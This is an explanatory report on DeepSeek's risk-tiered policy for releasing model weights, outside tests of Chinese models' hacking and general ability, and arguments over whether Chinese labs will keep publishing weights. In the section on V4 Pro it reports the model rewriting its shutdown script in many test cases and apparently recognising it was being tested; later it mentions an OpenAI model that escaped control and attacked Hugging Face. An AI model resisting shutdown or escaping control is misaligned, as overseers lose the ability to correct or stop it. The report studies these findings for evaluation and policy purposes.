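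Suppose a new DeepSeek model is weaker than the best open model in chemistry and biology, manipulation, and loss of control, but matches the best closed model in cyberattack. It is L1 in the first three areas and L3 in cyberattack. DeepSeek does not average the results, and it can't publish only the safe part of a set of weights, so the L3 rule decides whether anyone may download the model. DeepSeek could still sell API access if it approved that separately, with guardrails to block requests for attack code.

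To release the weights, DeepSeek would have to show that the risk of cyberattack was sufficiently far below the red line even without those guardrails. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it could postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot had tried to remove the ability by taking out hacking data before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. If DeepSeek did the same and the new version was weaker at cyberattack than the best open model, that version would be L1 in every area. But the change might also make the model worse at programming, which customers pay for, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

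### How rivals change a model's tier

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no numerical limits, but invented scores show how the tiers work. Suppose that its new model scores 82 out of 100 on a test of cyberattack ability, and that DeepSeek keeps the weights private while its rivals improve:

| | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
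| Six months later | 75 | 92 | 82 | L2 |
| A year later | 85 | 97 | 82 | L1 |

After a year, DeepSeek could release the weights without a red-line analysis, although the model would help an attacker as much as it did at launch. The argument for allowing this is that an attacker could by then download a better model from someone else, so DeepSeek's release would add little danger and would give defenders another model to run on their own systems.

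The argument is weaker if the best open model is too dangerous. A careless developer could publish a model that crossed DeepSeek's red line, and DeepSeek would then class anything slightly weaker as L1. DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, which should prevent the worst cases, but it reserves its most thorough analysis for L2 and L3 models. If several companies used the same method, each could justify its release by pointing to the others' releases while attackers gained access to increasingly capable models.

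Conversely, if other developers follow Moonshot and remove hacking skills from their open models, the best open model for hacking will improve more slowly, and DeepSeek's next model will reach L2 sooner.

The rule restricts a laboratory least while it is behind its rivals. If DeepSeek catches up with the leading closed models in one of the four areas, it will face its strictest condition just when publishing would attract the most attention. The ranking test in the draft export controls also depends on rivals' performance, but it covers general ability as well as dangerous skills.

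Comparing models may be difficult. A closed model's guardrails may block the questions that test its hacking ability, and DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's API when it tested R1. If DeepSeek underestimates the closed models, it will put its own model in L3 too early. It could use their developers' published scores, but those come from tests it did not run.

### Where DeepSeek's recent model would fall

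A test published a week before the policy suggests that the tiers would not have blocked the release of one of DeepSeek's recent models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares a version of V4 Pro with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks in China, found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best open model and the best closed model in all five areas it tested. These areas correspond to DeepSeek's four, except that Concordia AI treated biology and chemistry separately. On this evidence, V4 Pro would be L1 in all four.

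DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the test. Concordia AI says that it agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review or change the findings. V4 Pro was safer than its predecessor, but it broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them. In tests of whether it would resist being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about these figures because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

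Concordia also found V4 Pro clearly more willing than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics, even though it was less able to manipulate them. Because the tiers mainly measure ability, they can miss a model that is less capable than its rivals but does more harm because it refuses less often. DeepSeek also asks about a model's tendencies, which could address this problem, but only if its staff are willing to hold back an L1 model because of the answer.

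### What DeepSeek will publish and what stays internal

DeepSeek promises a model card, a short public description, with every general-purpose model it releases. According to Zhidongxi, the card must give:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, the kinds of input it handles, its context length and its number of parameters
- how DeepSeek distributes it, and under what licence
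- its intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the training data and of how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including any outside tests), the main conclusions and the reasons for release

Under DeepSeek's policy, a technical report will follow only "where appropriate", so the company could comply while publishing much less about its methods than it did for R1.

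The card must explain why DeepSeek released a model, but not why it kept the weights private. A model offered only through DeepSeek's API will therefore have a card, but the card might not explain why the weights were withheld. A model that DeepSeek uses only internally would have no card, because the policy applies to the hosted service and to open weights.

ChinaTechNews criticises the lack of numerical limits and notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analysis for L3 models. Companies in Europe that want to use the weights for high-risk purposes may therefore have to retest them. Zhidongxi asks how DeepSeek will measure the safety margin and whether it will keep testing without guardrails. 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek is not known to have replied.

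Keeping parts of such an analysis private makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. But DeepSeek could publish the tier, the risk area and the approximate size of the margin without revealing anything dangerous.

The lack of publication matters more when DeepSeek withholds a model than when it releases one, because outside researchers can test a withheld model only through an API, if DeepSeek offers one. If DeepSeek releases a model that it wrongly classed as L1, researchers can test the weights and find the mistake, though by then it will be too late to recall them.

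DeepSeek also promises that its licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy, but it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how they are used. It would have to add conditions to make this safeguard enforceable, and criminals would ignore them.

### The ethics rules and the wider concern about AI risk

DeepSeek first disclosed that it had an ethics committee in the December policy, but Chinese rules already required one. On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. Companies engaged in AI work must set up a committee with expertise in technology, applications, ethics and law. The person in charge of a project that may pose ethical risks must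 submit the plan, the data sources and a risk assessment before the project begins. The committee normally decides within 30 days and can approve the project, require changes or reject it. At least five members must attend the meeting, and the committee must generally review an approved project again within a year.

The two ministries responsible for industry and for science also draw up a list of activities that need a second review. After its committee approves such a project, a private company like DeepSeek applies to its local authorities, which assemble experts to examine the decision, normally within another 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. Geopolitechs includes projects that can influence public opinion or make highly automated decisions in this high-risk category, so some language-model projects could need a second review.

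The measures mainly concern projects and do not single out the release of weights. But if DeepSeek uses the same committee for both, officials could influence what looks from outside like an internal safety decision.

The policy also draws on Chinese research into AI risk, referring to the types of red line in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published together. Concordia, which also tested one of DeepSeek's models, has relevant expertise from its work on the framework, but a second evaluator with no part in that work would be a better check on whether the red lines are in the right place.

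Official language about AI risk had become stronger by then. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Early that month the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China's account of Xi and Trump's meeting in Shenzhen called for AI to remain "always under human control".

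None of this shows that officials asked DeepSeek to write its policy. American companies had recently taken similar steps. 刘 notes that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. The four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests that DeepSeek had foreign customers and regulators in mind as well as Chinese ones.

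### Telling a safety decision from a state order

If DeepSeek announces next year that a model is too good at hacking to release, outsiders will have to decide whether to believe it. A company following an unpublished order could give the same explanation, and so could one that wanted customers to pay for its API.

An independent test through the API would help most in determining why DeepSeek is withholding the weights. If the model matched the best closed models at hacking, the safety explanation would be credible. It would be more credible if DeepSeek published a version without that ability, or released the original after better open models had appeared. If testers found nothing unusual in any of the four areas, commercial or political reasons would be more likely. A company withholding weights for commercial reasons would probably keep selling access abroad and might never release them,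 even if its rivals moved far ahead.

Chinese labs' models differ, so safety tests should lead the labs to withhold different models at different times. If several labs stopped publishing weights in the same few weeks, including weights of models that outside testers considered harmless, a state order would be a better explanation than safety tests. If papers about training methods, which DeepSeek's tiers do not cover, disappeared at the same time, that would also suggest a state order.

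Hacking is the hardest case, because the draft export controls would restrict or prohibit some of the same abilities. DeepSeek and the commerce ministry might both want to keep such a model's weights in China, and DeepSeek might decide to do so before anyone asked. Both treat API access more leniently than the transfer of the model itself. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains this distinction in the state's case. Continued API access would not show which of them had decided to keep the weights in China.

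In October, DeepSeek completed the state's registration for open releases without any known objection. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models but is not doing so now. The clearest evidence of such an intervention would be the ministry refusing to license a model that DeepSeek's committee had approved for release. But DeepSeek has promised to publish its reasons for a release only at the time of release, so outsiders might never learn of the committee's approval.

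## What outsiders can measure of Chinese AI capability

If DeepSeek decides to keep a model's weights private, outsiders lose their best means of checking what it can do. Researchers have independently tested most leading Chinese models, but they disagree about how far these models are behind the leading American ones. Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag range from about two to eight months.

### What testers can do with the weights

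Testers who have the weights can run the model on machines they control. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check it had set up the model correctly. It could then ask questions that DeepSeek had never seen. Testers who use a developer's API must send their questions to the company, which could keep them and use them to train its next model.

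A downloaded copy also stays the same, so anyone can run a harder test on it years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time. With the weights, researchers can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what a criminal could get from it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research requires weights.

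### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro nine benchmarks in five fields. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a simple average of the scores would mean little. CAISI instead adapted a method from school examinations, in which each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

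A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

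| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
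| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

The difference comes largely from the first three rows. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but fell well behind it on hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Those three of the nine benchmarks carry half the total weight, because CAISI weights each field equally and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. But someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science could reasonably weight the results differently and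 find a much shorter lag.

### Tests of hacking ability

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, some for novices and others for experts, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that simulation as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

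In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. One test they ran was ExploitBench, in which the model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running arbitrary code on the target.

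| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | — |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks (of 10 attempts) | — | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leaders. It completed one attack, which shows that it could break into a small, poorly defended network, though not reliably. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it depends on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak results. That would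 make sense if K3 had learned partly from American models that refuse to write attack code, but nobody has shown that it did.

Irregular, a private tester, was more impressed. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long sessions. K3 also solved some of Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on that benchmark at the end of 2025, and closed American models had their first successes on it in early 2026. The two assessments are compatible because K3 had reached a level that American models passed a few months earlier, while the newest American models had advanced further.

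Chinese models soon improved further. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Those were the company's own figures, but by November the research group Epoch AI had run a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

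### Reasons to doubt the tests

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag may be smaller on public benchmarks because the models were trained on the test questions, or very similar ones, or because developers work hardest on the tests that customers read about. The private benchmarks may also cover different skills.

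CAISI acknowledges that some outside parties may have seen its private ARC-AGI-2 questions. Testers of closed American models normally send their questions to an American company, but CAISI ran V4 Pro on machines that DeepSeek did not control. If questions leaked this way, the American models would have had an advantage, and V4 Pro would have looked further behind than it was.

CAISI is also part of a government with an interest in the result. Its parent, the Commerce Department, administers American export controls, and CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 with a headline about "shortcomings and risks". The department's preferred result is less obvious, because a large American lead suggests that restricting chips has worked, while a small one supports calls to restrict them further.

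Chinese state media, by contrast, have an interest in reporting a small gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's results, however, V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark, where both scored near the maximum, and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2.

The official estimates are still useful because anyone with enough hardware can repeat the public tests on the published weights. AISI also thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, since it did not adjust its setup to get the best performance from each one.

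### Why estimates of the lag differ

Several other groups have estimated the lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis to find the first public closed model that matched each open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* did much the same with another Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It also has a version for hacking, which Barry used in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

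| Estimate | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | V4 Pro | General | 2.2 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
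| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | General | 8 months |

The choice of benchmarks matters most for V4 Pro, which is at both ends of the table. The choice of dates also matters, because the lag between the same two models can have several correct values. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which must have come out on 1 September. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API 52 days later, on 23 October, and released the weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. When Raschka calculated the current lag on 3 December, it was 93 days.

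The same applies to GLM-5.3, which scores 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Those two GPT models date from March and April, six to seven months before Barry's estimate but only four to five months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

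An estimate of the gap based on matching individual models can shift by months after one unusually strong release. CAISI therefore also draws a trend line through each country's leading models and measures the distance between the lines. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines because they show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they can hide a sudden jump.

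The best Chinese open-weight models of late 2026 were probably two to four months behind the best public American models on well-known general tests when their weights came out. They were further behind on unfamiliar tasks, and about four to seven months behind in hacking.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates use release dates, which can differ from the dates when the laboratories finished their models. Suppose that an American company releases a model in November, as soon as it is ready. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in January but holds it until May. The releases are six months apart, but the companies reached that level of capability only two months apart. In general,

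$$\text{lag in capability}=\text{lag in release dates}-h_C+h_A$$

where $h_C$ and $h_A$ are the months for which the Chinese and American companies held their models. Here that is 6 − 4 + 0 = 2. If the American company had also held its model for four months, the true lag would be six months. If it had held its model for six months and the Chinese company for only one, the true lag would be eleven. Secrecy can therefore make Chinese laboratories look either further behind or closer than they are, depending on who holds models back for longer.

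If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights, the measured lag would grow by one day each day. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro rose by 29 days in 29 days, although the model had not changed. If nobody released a better open-weight model for a year, the figure would reach 458 days on 3 December 2027, regardless of what Chinese laboratories had built in the meantime.

The delays outsiders can see are short. Moonshot's is under two weeks. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, but by October Epoch AI was calling it an open-weight model. Google similarly gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 13 days before its public release. The true delays are longer, because a company has to finish and test a model before announcing it.

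Competition gives some reason to think that Chinese developers do not hold finished models for long before launching them. If Moonshot had held K3.1 Pro for four months before its October launch, it would have finished that model before it launched the weaker K3 in July. A company competing for customers would then have had little reason to launch K3.

Chinese laboratories have unreleased models. Officials discussed future models with companies in June and July, and MiniMax registered some in October. But every developer is working on its next model, so unreleased models are weak evidence of hidden ability. Public evidence does not show that any Chinese laboratory has kept a much stronger model secret for long, or how outsiders could rule that out. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest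 unknowns in AI security.

### What would remain without weights and papers

Outsiders could still do much of the testing through hosted access. The two institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and the licensing rules in the draft export controls would not cover API access. But testers could not remove the safeguards, keep their questions secret or be sure that they were testing the same model from one day to the next. The company could also block their accounts. Hosted access would not help them test a model that a laboratory used only internally.

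Outsiders can estimate how much computing power China has. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply by counting the cooling units on and around the buildings, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. They estimated that the campus had computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 36,000 and 141,000. The largest American data centre has about 14 times as much computing power.

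At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, training a model that reaches the draft export controls' compute threshold would take 81 million chip hours. By that estimate, the whole campus could do this in about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could take between three and a half and thirteen weeks. But satellite images cannot show whether anyone has trained such a model there or is using the chips to answer customers' questions.

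Outsiders can roughly estimate China's total computing power from chip sales. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10% of the world's AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling makes these totals less certain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

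Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and images of China cannot show these. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger campus. Foreign cloud companies have records of these customers, so the governments of those companies' home countries could learn more about this computing than about chips in China.

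Outsiders could know exactly how many chips a laboratory has and still not know how good its models are. A laboratory with a better method could do much more with its chips than outsiders expected, as DeepSeek did with V3, and if it published no papers, outsiders would be slow to learn about the method.

Patent applications usually appear too late to help. China normally publishes them 18 months after filing, which is longer than any lag in the table, and inventors can keep a training method secret by not filing. Job advertisements can show that a company is building a team for a particular purpose, but not whether the team has succeeded. Papers on other subjects sometimes reveal more, as they did with China's hidden supercomputers, but only if scientists outside the laboratory use the system and publish their results.

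Leaks have revealed the travel limits, the July talks and what Liang told investors. They are better at showing that something exists than at showing how well it works, since a source can describe a model without being able to prove a test score. Leaks would become rarer if China treated them as national security offences, as officials reportedly considered.

### What Chinese and American laboratories disclose

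Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It found that DeepSeek disclosed little about its training data. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, below Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35) but well above Elon Musk's xAI (14). Meta, at 31, fell between the two Chinese companies.

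These scores do not measure how much outsiders can check. DeepSeek published its weights but scored three points lower than OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed, because publishing weights counts toward only a few of the 100 questions. If DeepSeek stopped releasing them, its score might hardly change, but testers could no longer run its models themselves.

American companies with closed models partly make up for this by cooperating with government testers. In the K3 assessment, the institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. DeepSeek has let Concordia AI, a Chinese evaluator, test a model without its guardrails, but no similar arrangement between a Chinese company and a foreign government is publicly known.

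## Arguments over whether Chinese labs will keep publishing

Some commentators think Chinese companies and the state gain too much from open release to give it up. Others expect the strongest models to become private while weaker ones stay open. Most of these forecasts date from April to October 2026, so events have already tested some of them.

### What a lab gains when it is behind

A company whose model is not the best cannot charge the highest price for it, so it gives up less by publishing. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that R1 then convinced its leaders they could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from the API. Li added that the company could not enter the American market any other way, because "people just don't accept your API". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung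 and Wang, 2026) quotes the interview with Li.

Chinese labs have gained users, but many of them pay nothing. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to better models and then to more adoption. Airbnb probably contributes little to that loop, because it runs its copies of Alibaba's models on American servers, where Alibaba cannot see how people use them. Paying customers may still follow the free ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Moonshot's API revenue reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3, although a better model would have attracted customers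 even without open weights.

Openness may also help a company keep its researchers. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

Alibaba and Z.ai kept new models private in spring 2026, so being behind is not enough to make a lab publish. Webster thinks Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, most likely did so for commercial reasons. The argument that labs publish because they are behind works better for start-ups without such a business. It would fail for them too if Moonshot fell further behind and still kept its next flagship model private.

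### Too few chips to serve everyone

A shortage of chips gives a lab another reason to publish. Suppose it can answer 10 million questions a day, but customers want to ask 30 million. If it releases the weights, other companies can answer the 20 million it would have turned away. Once it has enough chips for all 30 million, every question another company answers may be a lost sale.

Chinese labs have far fewer chips than their American rivals. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies spent at least $350 billion in capital on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put China's total at $98 billion.

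The companies' decisions only partly fit this explanation. Moonshot ran out of capacity in July and published K3 that month, as it had promised, but Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo private during the same shortage. Alibaba has more servers than the start-ups, yet Webster reports that it resumed releasing the weights of its largest models with Qwen3.8. If companies with plenty of chips keep publishing their best models, scarcity cannot be the main reason for publishing. Alibaba is only a partial example, since it also began seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host its models.

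American policy affects how long the shortage lasts. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* describes a November 2026 rule that limits China's remote use of advanced American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement of such controls would give America 12 times China's computing power in 2027, rather than 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly and 5 if it grew fast. If America instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030.

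Strict American chip controls might therefore keep Chinese models open for longer, and a rapid increase in Huawei's production might lead labs to close them sooner. But labs also need chips for training, and a lab with too few will have no models worth publishing.

### Influence through foreign users

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that openness has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop it, according to The Strategist. In November 2026 a joint report by the US House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China made a more hostile version of this argument. It calls open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), and quotes an order from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

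The committees wanted to justify American countermeasures, but some Chinese scholars describe the benefits in similar terms. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules".

Sharma explains why free models give China less power than they seem to. A country that has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely, so China's influence comes from the next version and from the chips, cloud services and training that go with it. Users can switch to another model, but it takes time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If Beijing stopped open releases, it would lose much of this influence because foreign users would no longer expect a next version.

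Cheung and Wang add a domestic reason for labs to keep publishing. Chinese ministries, banks and the army need a model's weights to run it offline on classified data. That is true, but a developer can give them the weights without publishing them. Z.ai earned most of its revenue in early 2025 by installing models on clients' own machines.

Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the government's support for open weights may not last. A model that developing countries wanted and Chinese officials considered risky would be a good test of how much those officials value foreign influence. Twenty-nine countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. If officials blocked a release that those governments were waiting for, it would show that foreign influence matters less to them than Sheehan thinks.

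### Whether a lab stays open once it leads

A leading lab has more to lose by publishing its weights, because competitors could then sell the best model to customers who would otherwise have to buy it from that lab. It also needs less publicity, and foreign customers who distrust Chinese companies may accept its API if nothing else is as good. According to The Strategist, withholding China's best models could make strategic sense if they overtook American ones.

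The best evidence for this is that ByteDance and Kuaishou keep their leading video models closed. But ByteDance also keeps its best language models closed, so its position in video may not be the reason.

Among language models, the evidence so far points against the argument that Chinese labs will stop publishing once they lead. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights even though the model had ranked second on a widely used index. This is only a partial test, because no Chinese company has yet had the best general model for long enough to show what it would do. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Fortune (2026). If a Chinese company took first place and still published within weeks, the argument would be wrong about that company.

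ChinaTalk forecast in April that labs would close their best models, basing this more on money than on rank. It thought some labs would still publish weaker models, since distillation had made these cheap to train. Moonshot and Alibaba have since released stronger models than it expected. But distillation is becoming harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October to stop rivals from extracting its models' reasoning. If these safeguards make competitive models more expensive to train, giving the models away will be harder to justify.

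### Models that could help attackers

In July 2026 Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China, like the United States, might conclude that models with the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos are "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026). The Strategist cited estimates that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months away from such a model. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download.

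The House committees report that in September an American developer found the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese lab, about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had judged that early version of Mythos too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could download Z.ai's model, and the committees say that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

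This is strong evidence against the claim that China will close any model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence about models that match the best American systems of their day, because software companies had already had five months to repair flaws that Mythos Preview could find. It also provides little evidence about biology, where a single misuse could be much worse.

Officials may also worry more about attacks on China than about attacks elsewhere. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, though it removed hacking data first.

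Open models can help defenders too. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help fight off an attack by an OpenAI model that had escaped control.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger ones. The point about computing power looks weak, because Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox at a cost many criminals could afford.

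The wider argument about danger would fail if Chinese labs kept publishing models that matched the best American ones in hacking or biology, without removing those skills. But CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that nobody can measure dangerous abilities reliably. A lab or ministry might therefore release such a model by mistake, so the release would not prove that it had accepted the risk.

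### Webster on what might change Beijing's mind

Webster concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. He asks what might make them judge a later model differently.

Webster doubts that China will ban open models over the often-suggested risk that dissidents will use them to evade censorship and organise against the Party. People in China have to verify their identity to use the internet and its main platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a large audience. Chinese developers also train some political limits into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

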